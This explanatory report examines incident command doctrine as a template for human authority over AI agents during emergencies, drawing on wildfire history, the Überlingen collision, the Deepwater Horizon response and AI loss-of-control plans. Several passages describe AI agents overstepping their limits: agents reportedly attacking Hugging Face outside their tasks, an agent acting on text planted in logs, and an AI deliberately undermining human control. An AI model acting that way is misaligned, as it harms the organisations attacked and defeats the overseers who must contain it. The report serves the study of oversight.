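# Incident command doctrine as a template for human authority over AI agents in crises

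## Incident command and the problem of fast AI agents

Most emergency services in the United States use the Incident Command System (ICS), a structure of temporary roles and procedures, to run a response. Fire agencies and federal researchers built it in southern California in the 1970s, and its use has since spread from wildfires to floods, chemical spills and computer failures. People from several organisations take up posts in one temporary organisation, which lasts until the emergency ends and is led by an incident commander with authority over the whole response.

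Incident response teams now use AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions through tools, with little or no step-by-step human direction. During a cyber attack, an agent can read a server's logs, disconnect a computer from the network or cancel a stolen password in seconds, and many agents can do this at once. A person checking each step beforehand would need minutes, during which the attack would continue. But a mistaken agent acts just as fast as a sound one. Someone in the response therefore has to be able to direct the agents, limit what they may access or change, and stop them, and everyone else has to know who that person is. Fire services have worked on this problem with human responders for fifty years, but it is much less clear that their solutions work for agents that act faster than a supervisor can read.

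### The fires of 1970

Between September 22 and October 4, 1970, hot, dry winds drove 17 major wildfires over half a million acres of southern California. The fires killed sixteen people and destroyed nearly 700 structures. Richard Chase, who helped manage the Forest Service research that resulted, wrote in *FIRESCOPE* (1980) that federal, state and local fire services had cooperated well. But they had no central source of current facts about the fires across the region, so nobody could set sensible priorities for scarce crews and engines. Radio traffic was heavy and ran over too many frequencies. The agencies also differed in their terms, organisation and procedures. According to *History of ICS*, an unofficial account on a training firm's website, fire engines heading north passed others heading south, and several agencies set up separate command posts for the same fire.

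A House subcommittee recommended $900,000 for research on fire command and control, and wanted the Forest Service laboratory at Riverside to work on detecting and mapping fires from the air. The researchers and local fire agencies studied the problem together and decided that aerial mapping was only part of it. They widened the project to cover how agencies gather all kinds of information and act on it jointly. This is a useful precedent because much of what AI agents offer emergency responders today is faster sensing and analysis, and the people who had lived through the 1970 fires did not think that would fix poor coordination.

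The project took the name FIRESCOPE, for Firefighting Resources of Southern California Organized for Potential Emergencies. From 1972 it brought together the Forest Service, two state agencies and the fire departments of Los Angeles city and of Los Angeles, Ventura and Santa Barbara counties. It produced ICS, which organises the people at one incident, and the Multiagency Coordination System, which allocates crews and equipment among many incidents but has no operational authority of its own. Visitors found this second system hard to believe. *History of ICS* recounts a story from Robert Irwin, the programme's manager. After Vice President Mondale admired the coordination centre in 1980, five Army colonels came to see it, and each took Irwin aside to ask who was really in charge. Irwin answered that the process and its forms were running things.

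Adoption was slow, partly for lack of money. Chase reported that funds to install the system did not arrive during the five-year research phase and that full agreement among the partners "remained an elusive goal". FIRESCOPE's *Some Highlights of the Evolution of the Incident Command System* dates the agencies' formal agreement on common terms and procedures to 1976 and the first successful uses on wildfires to 1978. California's forestry department adopted ICS in 1980. National use for every kind of emergency became federal policy only after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when a presidential directive called for one standard approach. This led to the National Incident Management System (NIMS), a federal framework that includes ICS. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) published the first NIMS document in 2004 and revised it in 2008 and 2017, according to its *IS-700.b An Introduction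 to the National Incident Management System*. States and cities had to use NIMS to receive federal preparedness money. In May 2026 a council reviewing FEMA proposed merging or abolishing several of the agency's programmes but keeping the NIMS standards, according to NSDA's *FEMA Review Council Releases Report* (2026).

### How the organisation grows and shrinks

The incident commander heads the organisation. A small command staff reports directly to the commander: a public information officer, a liaison officer who deals with other organisations, and a safety officer who watches for danger and may stop unsafe work. The organisation below them has four sections. Operations does the hands-on work, such as cutting a firebreak or shutting an intruder out of a network. Planning collects information, tracks crews and equipment, and prepares the incident action plan, which sets the objectives, assignments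 and safety limits for the next operational period, often 12 or 24 hours. Logistics finds people, supplies and communications. Finance and administration handles contracts, costs and claims.

Few incidents need all of this. FEMA's *NIMS Basic* (2006) calls for filling only the posts that the task requires, closing them when they are no longer needed, and having the next level up do the work of any unfilled post. At a dumpster fire, the officer on the only fire engine acts as commander, planner and safety officer. If the fire spreads to a building and more engines come, that officer appoints section chiefs and may hand command to someone more senior.

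Under incident command doctrine, the commander remains responsible for any function that has not been delegated, so every function has an owner even when a post is empty. If an AI agent takes over the planning section's work of sorting incoming reports and then fails, the doctrine determines who must take over the work, but it doesn't ensure that this person has followed the reports closely enough to do it.

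FEMA's *NIMS Management Characteristics* lists fourteen principles behind the structure. Five concern who commands whom: chain of command and unity of command, unified command, establishing and transferring command, a manageable span of control, and modular organisation. Three give responders a common language and plan: shared terminology, management by objectives, and incident action planning. The other six cover information, people and equipment: integrated communications, information and intelligence management, accountability, dispatch and deployment, comprehensive resource management, and the location of facilities such as camps and staging areas. Some, such as the location of facilities, have little to do with software. The principles in the table directly concern who controls an agent.

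| Characteristic | The rule for people | What AI agents put in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of command and unity of command | Each responder reports to one supervisor | Whether an agent that takes input from many people and programs has one supervisor |
| Manageable span of control | A supervisor directs only a handful of subordinates | Whether any such number makes sense for agents |
| Management by objectives; incident action planning | The commander sets measurable objectives, and a plan turns them into assignments | How far orders written beforehand can replace approval of each action |
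| Accountability; resource management; dispatch and deployment | Responders check in and out, and nobody turns up unrequested | Whether anyone can list the agents at work and rely on their reports |
| Establishment and transfer of command | The outgoing commander briefs the incoming one, and everyone learns of the change | Whether a person can take over from an agent in the middle of a task |
| Unified command | Organisations command jointly and keep their own legal authority | Who decides when an agent's developer, its user and its victim are different organisations |

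### From fire engines to servers

Software companies run services that fail at night, across time zones and in ways that no single engineer understands, so some of them adopted a small part of the fire service's incident command system. Tanya Reilly, an engineer at Squarespace, pointed out in Increment's *Embrace your inner incident commander* (2021) that the full system has 36 named roles and templates for assigning radio frequencies, most of which technology firms will never use. The part they valued was the commander, who directs the response and leaves the repair to others.

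Google's *Managing Incidents* describes an invented outage in which an on-call engineer named Mary is struggling with failing data centres. A colleague, Malcolm, has an idea about the servers' processors and changes the live system without telling her. The servers restart with his change and fail. Fire commanders call this freelancing, and Google borrowed the term along with the remedy, which is that one person holds command and only the operations team may modify the system during the incident. An earlier version, published by USENIX in 2015, said more bluntly that perhaps nobody, not even Mary, had been in charge. An AI agent with broad permissions and a plausible theory could behave much like Malcolm, but it would act faster, trying a second idea before Mary had noticed the first.

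Google's *Incident Response* describes a case that shows how long human responders can take to organize. At 6:41 one morning, an engineer in London received an alert that customers could not create new computing clusters. She declared an incident at 7:06 and became its commander by default, but the first responders kept investigating separately. About two hours after the alert, a more experienced colleague in Seattle took command and set up a formal structure with an operations lead and a communications lead. The cause was a corrupted file in a European storage system, and errors there had stopped by 12:11. Forty-one people had joined the chat channel, and responders had formed seven task forces. Google's reviewers thought the formal structure should have been set up sooner. The delay was tolerable because a corrupted file stays where it is, whereas an intruder or a harmful agent would have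 used those two hours to do more damage.

Google credits incident management with shorter outages and less stressed staff, though it gives no figures. PagerDuty, a company that sells incident-response software, adapted its process from NIMS and has its commanders work from checklists, and its *Training Overview* refers engineers to FEMA's courses. Both companies are describing methods they chose, so their accounts are better evidence that the commander's role can be adapted from fires to server outages than of how much it helps. Chase's earlier warning about FIRESCOPE also applies to them. Its designers aimed to make the whole system effective, and he cautioned that agencies that adopted only selected parts might not see the expected benefits.

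Industrial cybersecurity borrowed more of the original. Its programme is called ICS4ICS, short for Incident Command System for Industrial Control Systems, which are the computers that run power plants, pipelines and factories. Elsewhere in this report, ICS means incident command system. The ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance, an industry body, created the programme with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and response teams from more than 60 member companies. In July 2021, four people earned incident commander credentials, according to the Alliance. That November, the programme's chair, Megan Samford, gave a House committee her testimony, *The Evolving Cybersecurity Landscape* (2021), and the Alliance announced a first public exercise in Miami for April 2022.

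ICS4ICS kept FEMA's forms and its planning cycle, in which the team sets objectives, writes a plan, carries it out and starts again. ISA, the engineering society behind the Alliance, expected the cycle to repeat about every six hours, with a second shift to relieve the first (ISA 2022). That may be quick enough for a cyber attack run by people, but an AI agent can take thousands of actions in six hours, so a plan made on that cycle can govern agents only through the limits it sets beforehand.

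### Agents that help and agents that cause the incident

A commander may encounter AI agents in two roles. A responding agent works for the people handling the incident. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agents built on large language models, describes one called Cyber-Sleuth, which reads recorded network traffic and system logs to identify the service under attack and the known weakness the attacker used, and to judge whether the attack succeeded. An agent at fault is one whose own unintended actions are the incident. In July 2026, according to TechChannel's *Authority Maps for AI Agents*, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without human approval and while recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

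A responding agent fits on the organisation chart. It can have a supervisor, an assignment and a list of systems it may touch, and the practical difficulty is keeping up with it. An agent at fault seems more like the fire, because the commander has to contain it rather than direct it. Unlike a fire, it has an operator, the organisation that started it, pays for the computers it runs on and issued its passwords. The operator may have the surest way to stop the agent, but it need not be the organisation under attack and may not know that anything is wrong. A responding agent can also become an agent at fault during a response, as Malcolm did, and the commander then has to contain a member of the response team.

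### Trained and willing subordinates

The designers of ICS started from agencies that wanted to help one another but could not coordinate, and their solution reflects that. Chase wrote that joint action presumed common terminology and minimum standards of training and qualification for anyone an agency might send. The narrator of a FEMA training video tells students that ICS "counts on each of us taking personal accountability for our own actions". Google advises trusting people and giving them full autonomy within their roles. Reilly went further and argued that an incident commander is useful only if everyone believes in the role; otherwise the commander is just another person adding to the noise.

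So the doctrine helps much more with confusion than with a subordinate that understands an order and does something else. This weakness rarely matters with people, because firefighters who ignore the commander risk injury, a damaged reputation and losing their career, and most would not want to ignore the commander anyway. None of this obviously applies to an AI agent. The Hugging Face attack suggests that an agent can understand the limits of its assignment and cross them anyway, which training and a clear briefing do not prevent.

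Agents do have some advantages over human responders. Whoever controls an agent's credentials can cut off its access at once, whereas a commander has no equivalent way to stop a firefighter from acting. That person can also have a record of every command the agent issued. Agents do not tire, and they can read the whole incident log before starting work. Technical control might therefore partly replace the character and training that commanders rely on in people, but only where the controls exist, the commander can reach them and the agent cannot get around them.

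### No direct test so far

No published study appears to have tested ICS itself as a command structure for AI agents. The closest is *Human Machine Social Hybrid Intelligence* (2025), which placed three people and five AI agents in a chemical-spill scenario. The people were an incident commander with the final say on strategy, a chemical expert and a logistics officer. One agent merged the incoming data, another forecast the spread of the plume and the movement of crowds, a third allocated crews and buses, a fourth looked for flaws in proposed plans, and the last explained the agents' work to the humans and collected their feedback. The job titles come from incident command, but the researchers set out to examine their own method for sharing decisions between experts and agents, so the study does not show whether the rules of ICS would do better or worse than another arrangement.

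Other work addresses single features of incident command. *Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response* (2025) compared giving a language model one broad request with giving it three narrower ones, which asked it in turn to diagnose a computer failure, propose repairs and assess their risks. That resembles the division of labour between ICS sections. But each "agent" was a single call to the same very small model, and ordinary program code collected the answers, so the trial had no commander and no subordinates who could disobey orders.

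*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a scenario closer to a real disaster, though the system is a design on paper. Agents for triage, logistics, field assessment and communication work from a mobile command post, and a human incident commander must approve any evacuation order. When a new hazard appears, the coordinating software creates a hazardous-materials agent and reconfigures the others to use its findings. Under FEMA's rules, the incident commander decides whether to expand the organisation. In this design the software makes that decision, and by the time the commander is asked to approve an evacuation, the recommendation rests on the work of an agent the commander may never have asked for.

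Practitioners have started to recommend incident command for AI agents. NHIMG, an industry publisher on the accounts and keys that software uses, advises companies to name one incident commander for each event and to give the response team clear authority to suspend those accounts. The advice is sensible, but no experiment supports it. For now, the case for using ICS as a template rests on analogy and on evidence about its separate parts, which comes from wildfire and disaster reviews, research on people who supervise automation, and the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026.

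## Unity of command: one supervisor for each responder

Under FEMA's *Unity of Command*, anyone assigned to an incident reports to only one ICS supervisor and accepts work assignments only from that supervisor. Unity of command is separate from chain of command, the line of authority that runs from the incident commander down through the ranks, although the two usually appear together. A response can have a clear chain of command and still break unity of command, for example if the operations chief and the logistics chief both give orders to the same truck driver.

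The rule also suspends a responder's usual reporting line. A county engineer assigned to a flood stops reporting to the head of the county's engineering department until the assignment ends. FEMA keeps the ICS organisation separate from any agency's structure because confusion over job titles and hierarchies had hampered earlier responses.

Unity of command is meant to end the confusion that conflicting instructions cause, according to FEMA's *NIMS Management Characteristic*. A crew with conflicting orders from two supervisors has to choose one, and the other supervisor may not find out until something depends on the dropped order. The rule also addresses freelancing, as when Malcolm, a fictional engineer in an example from Google, changed a live system on his own.

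### Simon's objection

Herbert Simon argued in *The Proverbs of Administration* (1946) that the management principles of the 1940s contradicted each other, as proverbs like "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" do. He argued that unity of command, for example, contradicts specialisation, another accepted principle.

In this argument, a subordinate accepts authority by letting someone else's decision guide their behaviour, whatever they think of its merits. Organisations use this authority to have each decision made by someone with the relevant expertise. But many jobs need more than one kind of expertise. If a school department's accountant answers only to an educator, the finance department cannot give the accountant a direct order about accounting. It can only advise, and the educator may ignore the advice.

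Luther Gulick, the best-known defender of the rule, had admitted that following it rigidly could produce absurdities, but he thought them trivial compared with the confusion and irresponsibility that came from having several bosses. Simon agreed that having several bosses would cause some confusion but thought this might be worth accepting for better decisions, and pointed out that nobody had published evidence either way. In Simon's view, no organisation had ever followed the rule strictly. For example, an officer who fills in requisitions the way the accounting department requires is under that department's authority in that matter.

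Simon defended a narrower rule, that when two authoritative commands conflict, the subordinate should be expected to obey one specific person. Even this rule has a drawback, because in a dispute only the expertise of that person's branch counts.

ICS deals with the objection by separating advice from assignments. A chemist at a spill may warn any crew that water will react with the chemical, and the planning section may send its weather forecast to everyone, but only the crew's own supervisor decides whether to change its assignment. The main exception is the safety officer's power to stop unsafe work. Simon would probably have replied that a crew which always does what the chemist recommends is under the chemist's authority, whatever the organisation chart shows. That is true, but the chart is still needed to establish whom the crew obeys when the chemist and the supervisor disagree and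 the crew has no time to settle the dispute.

### The collision at Überlingen

Simon wrote about people, but an automatic system can also give an expert order, and it usually has no place on the organisation chart. The consequences became clear in aviation late on the evening of July 1, 2002. A Tupolev airliner with 69 people aboard, bound from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing courses near Überlingen, in southern Germany. An air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for both.

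Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that tracks nearby aircraft through their radio transponders and gives pilots spoken orders to climb or descend. When two equipped aircraft converge, the systems order one to climb and the other to descend.

The German accident investigation bureau's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004) reconstructs the last minutes before the collision. The controller was alone because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice managers had tolerated for years on quiet nights. He was covering two workstations and guiding a delayed Airbus on a different frequency. Technicians had put the radar system into a reduced mode that lacked the usual visual warning of converging aircraft, and he did not know the warning was missing. The direct telephone lines were also out of service. A controller in Karlsruhe received an alert about the two aircraft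 two minutes before the collision and tried to call Zurich, but could not get through.

Fifty seconds before the collision, TCAS announced "traffic, traffic" in both cockpits. Seven seconds later the controller told the Tupolev to descend, and its crew pushed the nose down. Just as the controller finished speaking, TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's captain obeyed at once. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb. The instructor replied, "He is guiding us down," meaning the controller, and the copilot asked whether they should descend.

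The controller had heard no acknowledgement, so he broke in and repeated his order. He also told the crew that the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left. Both aircraft were now descending. The Boeing's crew reported their TCAS descent by radio, but the two pilots spoke at the same time and a call from the Airbus overlapped the rest of their report. The controller, who had turned back to the Airbus, did not register it. Eight seconds before the collision, TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb faster, and the copilot again called out that the order was to climb. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing everyone on board both.

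Each crew had obeyed an authority that it had reason to trust. The Tupolev's operating manual described air traffic control as the main condition of avoiding collisions and listed the response to a TCAS climb order as a recommendation, but elsewhere it prohibited any manoeuvre against such an order. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* recounts that the TCAS manufacturer's own guide called the system a "back-up" to air traffic control. Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, written for pilots, says that American-trained pilots had always put TCAS first. Official documents also disagreed about who commanded the Tupolev. The airline's named the pilot in the left seat, who was flying under supervision, and the aviation ministry's named the instructor.

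In October 2002, before issuing its final report, BFU asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body that sets the rules of the air, to require pilots to follow TCAS whatever the controller said. Japan had made the same request after a near-collision between two of its airliners in 2001. According to MiGFlug, ICAO changed the rule in November 2003, and a TCAS order now takes precedence over a controller's instruction.

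There were good reasons to choose TCAS over the controller. The two TCAS units coordinated their orders, which the controller could not see. TCAS is designed on the assumption that pilots will start to respond within five seconds. BFU wanted Zurich's radar display to refresh within eight seconds, so even with that improvement the controller might have been looking at a picture more than five seconds old.

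These reasons are specific to TCAS, which does one narrow job and can give only a few orders. An AI agent that can reconfigure a network can be wrong in many more ways, and for most of its actions the human order should probably take precedence. The Tupolev's crew had about half a minute to decide which order to follow, because regulators had left that question open for years. For AI agents too, somebody has to settle the precedence beforehand, for each kind of action, and tell everyone concerned.

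A written rule about which instruction to follow may not be enough. In a later near miss that Swiss authorities investigated, one crew began to follow TCAS and then went back to the controller's instruction, and the aircraft came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally. BFU had also recommended sending TCAS orders automatically to the controller's screen. The equivalent for a commander who lets an agent act first is immediate notice of what the agent has done, so that the next order does not contradict it.

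### Who can give an agent instructions

A firefighter can usually tell an order from a remark, but this is harder for an AI agent built on a language model, which receives nearly everything as text from many sources. The developer has trained the model to follow certain rules. The vendor that built the product may have added instructions and can change them in an update. The operator writes standing instructions for its organisation, and a user types a request. Other agents send tasks and results. The agent also reads logs, emails and web pages, where an attacker may have planted text that looks like an order. Models are trained to give some of these sources more weight than others, but this training can fail.

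FEMA's point about day-to-day supervisors matters for AI agents too. Suppose a company's IT department uses an agent to install updates every night. When an attack begins, the incident commander takes charge and the human staff change their reporting lines. Unless somebody also cancels the agent's standing instructions from its usual supervisor, it will keep restarting servers at two in the morning and may destroy evidence that the investigators need.

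A large emergency could bring together agents from many suppliers. RAND's *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (2026) identified 1,179 AI-enabled products on the market for preparing for, responding to and recovering from emergencies in the United States, though many are probably not agents. Still, a county, a state agency and a power company that buy separately are unlikely to end up with systems that recognise the same supervisor.

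Unity of command depends on discipline among human responders, but permissions and credentials can partly enforce it for agents. When an agent joins the response, the command can issue it a temporary credential and suspend its ordinary ones. The command can also keep an assignment record for each agent that lists its one supervisor, the systems it may touch, the actions it may take and when the permission expires. A conventional program between the agent and those systems checks every action against the record and blocks any that fall outside it. Only the named supervisor can change the record. Messages from users, vendors and other agents still reach the agent but cannot widen its permissions, so the software enforces the ICS distinction between advice and assignments.

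If an agent starts other agents to share the work, each of them also needs one supervisor. The first agent can fill that role, but it should not be able to grant them permissions it lacks, and the line of authority has to lead back to a person.

The method has gaps. An agent with permission to isolate any server in a building can still act on planted text and isolate the wrong one, because the checking program checks only whether the action is permitted. The vendor's update channel bypasses the assignment record, since an update changes the agent itself, so the command needs the vendor to freeze updates during the response. And because all assignments come from a single source, an intruder who steals the supervisor's account gains control of every agent that reports to it.

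The command may not control the credentials that an agent at fault uses, because they may belong to another company or the agent may have collected some that nobody has listed. An assignment record cannot restrict an agent that can reach the same systems by another route.

### Two agents on one server

AI agents can undo each other's work even when each follows its instructions. In a hypothetical case, a hospital runs its appointment system on one server. It has instructed a security agent from one vendor to isolate any machine that communicates with a known attacker, and an availability agent from another vendor to restore any service that goes down. The security agent reports to the head of security and the availability agent to the head of IT operations, and both managers are asleep.

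At 2:10 a.m. an intruder begins copying patient records from the server. The security agent detects the traffic after 20 seconds and blocks the server's network connection. The availability agent finds the appointment system unreachable, traces the fault to a new firewall rule and removes the rule after 40 seconds. The intruder's program reconnects, and the security agent blocks it again.

Each cycle takes a minute, and the server is connected for 20 seconds of it. Over half an hour, that gives the intruder ten minutes to copy data. The appointment system is down for two thirds of the half hour and too unstable to use for the rest. Both agents have followed their instructions perfectly, and each has logged a long series of successes.

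A better model might not help, because neither agent has made a mistake it could recognise from its own instructions. The aircraft collision-avoidance system TCAS prevents this problem by having the units on the two aircraft coordinate, but two competing vendors may not have built such a link between their agents.

Under unity of command, both agents would report to one person in the operations section from the start of the incident. That supervisor would assign the security agent to keep the server isolated and the availability agent to build a clean replacement on another machine. To reinforce these assignments, only the security agent would have permission to change the server's network connection. The availability agent could read the server's status and create new servers.

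At 2:10 a.m., there is no supervisor yet, so the hospital needs an order of precedence that works before anyone wakes up, such as a rule that isolation stands until the incident commander lifts it. The security agent would attach a lock to the firewall rule with the incident number and the name of whoever may remove the lock, and the availability agent would have no permission to override it. But disconnecting some machines, such as a server that runs patient monitors, could do more harm than the theft, so the hospital also has to list exceptions beforehand.

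### Several organisations, one plan

The hospital owns the server and employs both managers, so it can settle the matter by itself. Many incidents involve organisations that have no authority over one another, and ICS handles these through unified command. Each organisation with responsibility for the incident supplies a commander, and the commanders agree on one set of objectives and one plan. They share a single staff, so each responder still has one supervisor. The commanders are supposed to resolve disagreements among themselves before anyone issues orders.

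Under US oil spill regulations, federal officials, state officials and the company responsible for the spill share command. Because they may not agree in time, the regulations give the final decision to a federal on-scene coordinator. For coastal waters, the Coast Guard designates one of its officers as coordinator before any spill occurs.

The arrangement faced a major test in 2010, when the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig sank in the Gulf of Mexico on April 22 and BP's well, nearly a mile below the surface, leaked until July 15. IADC's *Unified Command*, a summary from the drilling contractors' trade association, dates the regional headquarters to April 23. Its members eventually included the federal government, four states and BP. The government also appointed its first National Incident Commander, Admiral Thad Allen of the Coast Guard. His account, the US Coast Guard's *National Incident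 Commander's Report* (2010), estimates the spill at 4.9 million barrels and puts the response at more than 47,000 people.

### The company that caused the spill

BP was in the command because the law requires a polluter to clean up its spill and pay for the work. A polluter also usually knows its own equipment best. The government had little choice but to rely on BP, because the Coast Guard's expertise was in oil on the surface, and officials who searched the military and the scientific agencies for people who understood well blowouts found almost none. BP was not well prepared either. According to IADC's *BP's Role*, the company's only tested method of stopping a deepwater blowout was to drill a relief well, which takes months.

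How much BP controlled is disputed. *Decision-Making Within the Unified Command*, a draft staff paper from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, gives the fullest account of the company's role. Most Coast Guard posts at one command centre had a BP counterpart, and in some parts of the organisation a Coast Guard member reported to a BP employee. BP ran the underwater robots, directed the ships above the well and controlled access to the wellhead throughout. Some Coast Guard responders told the Commission's staff that they had been more like observers during the earliest attempts to stop the leak.

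Allen rejected the idea that BP had been in charge. He wrote that the federal government directed the response and BP carried it out, and he issued 17 directives to the company himself. The two accounts can be reconciled, since Allen described who had the authority to decide and the Commission's staff described who had the robots and the knowledge.

BP's plans went through a hazard review in Houston, then to the federal offshore drilling regulator, and finally to the on-scene coordinator for approval. The regulator's staff did not try to dictate whether BP should attempt an operation and did not propose alternatives, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *MMS shortcomings changed government response to Macondo well oil spill*. An official in that position can refuse a plan but is hardly commanding. This changed when a team of government scientists under Energy Secretary Steven Chu learned enough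 to challenge BP's proposals. The team eventually had a veto over the work on the well, although the oil spill plan gave Chu's department no role.

BP's interests also differed from the public's on some questions, though everyone wanted the leak stopped. The civil penalty could depend on the number of barrels spilled, at $1,000 each or $3,000 in a case of gross negligence, so BP stood to gain from a low estimate of the flow. Its early estimate was 1,000 barrels a day, which government scientists raised to 5,000 on April 28. Allen's total averages about 56,000 a day over the 87 days he counted. This doesn't prove that BP falsified anything, and responders insisted that they had planned for the worst case anyway. Still, the Commission's staff thought the government had particular reason to use its own scientists to estimate the flow. They also raised the possibility, without fully considering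 it, of giving an independent third party the power to deploy the polluter's resources.

The command structure lost authority in other ways too. Early in the response, BP gave $25 million to each of four states outside the unified command. Some states and parishes spent part of BP's money on floating barriers, which left the command fewer to place where they were most needed. All five Gulf governors at some point personally took over as state on-scene coordinator. In Louisiana, every state decision then had to pass through the governor's office, which slowed the work. Cabinet members took over questions that the plan had assigned to standing committees of specialists, including the use of chemicals to disperse the oil.

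Allen called this the "political and social nullification" of the plan. The public did not accept that a polluter should help run the clean-up. State officials were used to a different law, under which the federal government supports the states, as it had after Hurricane Katrina. When a Coast Guard admiral referred to BP as "our partner" at a press conference, the Secretary of Homeland Security immediately corrected her. The government had held a national oil spill exercise only a month before the rig sank, but no Cabinet-level leaders had taken part.

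Allen still thought the plan was sound, and it supplied a legally recognised final decision-maker. But a unified command works only if the people outside it leave decisions to it, and many of them had never seen the plan.

### Who would command an AI incident

If an AI agent caused a crisis, its developer and operator could be in roughly the same position as BP. They would have caused the problem, know the most about it and control the surest means of stopping it. A victim might lose their help by keeping them out of the command, but letting them lead would mean trusting them to report on their own failure.

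| Party | What it controls | Where its interests may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, and often the service on which it runs | It may want to limit what outsiders learn about the model's faults |
| Operator | The agent's instructions, accounts and computers | It may want to keep its other agents running and to limit its liability |
| Victim | The systems under attack and the evidence on them | It may want every related agent stopped, whatever this costs other customers |
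| Government | Legal powers, and often contact with other victims | It may want to preserve evidence for a prosecution or keep details secret |

One company can fill two of these roles, and there can be many victims. The response to the Hugging Face attack of July 2026 depended on contact between Hugging Face and OpenAI, and neither company had authority over the other.

Dividing command according to who controls each system would probably work. The victim would command the defence of its own network, and the operator would stop the agent and revoke its credentials. A joint command would set the objectives and decide what has to stay off. The victim or an independent investigator should establish how far the agent got, because the AI company has a reason to understate it, as BP did with the flow rate. Where public safety is at stake, a government official needs the final say.

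The parties would also have to arrange much of this before the incident. Deepwater Horizon's regional command took about a day to set up after the rig sank, and an agent can do a great deal in a day. Stopping first and arguing afterwards is a sensible default for an agent that writes software, since it is easy to restart later, but a much riskier one for an agent balancing a power grid.

It is unclear who would have that last word in the United States. A presidential directive makes the Secretary of Homeland Security the principal federal official for domestic incidents, which could include a serious AI emergency. But the President's power to direct BP came from the Clean Water Act's oil spill provisions, which do not cover AI companies. CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, found that the administration's AI Action Plan left questions about authorities and implementation unanswered.

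### Plans for losing control of an AI system

Researchers have started to plan for the extreme case, in which an AI system escapes human control altogether. In the RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) define this as a situation where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. They found that governments and companies had no common framework for recognising such a situation and no clear thresholds for declaring an emergency. They recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition and on criteria for detection. They also want developers to write and practise procedures for escalating an alarm and to prepare fast, flexible containment measures, and governments to consider making incident reporting compulsory.

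These steps would help a commander. Without an agreed threshold, the developer may still be treating the event as a software fault while the victim is treating it as an attack, and neither will think a joint command is needed yet. Much of the other advice is about coordination between developers, government departments and AI safety institutes. Responders to the Gulf oil spill coordinated extensively but were still unsure who could decide about dispersants.

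*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) gives more detail about who would authorise what. It covers only catastrophic cases, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and divides the recoverable ones by cause. In an accidental loss of control, systems interact too fast or too closely for people to intervene, although no system is working against them. Gruetzemacher's remedy is a circuit breaker, an automatic cut-off that people install beforehand and can reset quickly, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash. In an adversarial loss of control, an AI system is deliberately undermining human control. The response then escalates in steps, each needing approval at a higher level than the last, and measures stay in place until people have verified that the threat is gone.

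The measures fall into three classes of severity. Class 0 stays within roughly one data centre and includes monitoring more closely and isolating particular systems. Class 1 restricts infrastructure more widely, for instance by shutting down cloud regions or parts of a network. Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure such as electricity, which could affect billions of people, and requires authorisation at the highest political level.

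Gruetzemacher's framework sensibly matches the decision-maker's rank to the damage a measure would do, and the oil spill plan had nothing so explicit for its largest category of spill. The framework's weak point is the division by cause. Whoever responds first has to judge, possibly within minutes, whether a system is malfunctioning or resisting, and the two call for different measures and different people. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the categories can overlap, and leaves detection and verification outside the framework. A unified command would need to decide beforehand whose judgement counts. The developer is best placed to make that judgement but also has the most to lose if the system is found to be resisting.

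Senior officials would also need practice. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which participants formed a simulated committee of the National Security Council and recommended a US response to an AI crisis. Officials at that level were missing from the 2010 oil spill exercise, and in the RAND exercise, too, other people played their parts.

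China has added AI to its existing emergency system. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as matters for monitoring and prevention, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. Two months later, Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidelines for generative AI service providers. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four severity levels and follow the four phases of China's emergency law: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery.

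With a place on the list, an AI emergency would fall to a system that already assigns responsibilities and moves resources. Officials would not have to spend the first days working out which law applied, as Louisiana's reportedly did in 2010. A place on the list does not supply the technical means, however. Zhang and colleagues think much of the implementation remains to be done, and their own proposals are mainly about prevention. They want developers to test models for dangerous capabilities and commit in advance to safeguards at set thresholds.

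Western rules have focused on reporting incidents to the government. California requires large developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's law allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The EU's code of practice sets a deadline of two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. An official who learns of an incident on that timetable can investigate it, warn other possible victims and perhaps join the command of a long response, but someone else will already have decided whether to stop the agent.

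## Span of control: how many agents one person can supervise

Assigning every agent a supervisor achieves little if one person supervises two hundred of them. ICS limits span of control, the number of people or units one supervisor directs. The recommended number is small, and one person supervising a few dozen agents during an incident would exceed it many times over.

### The numbers in the doctrine

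Older ICS courses taught a range, which FEMA's *ICS Principle* puts at three to seven people per supervisor. Supervising fewer than three is generally inefficient, and more than seven are generally too many for one person to manage. Current courses recommend one supervisor for every five subordinates, but FEMA's *NIMS Management* treats this ratio as a guideline. Effective incident management often requires a very different ratio, and FEMA leaves the choice to the judgement of the people at the incident.

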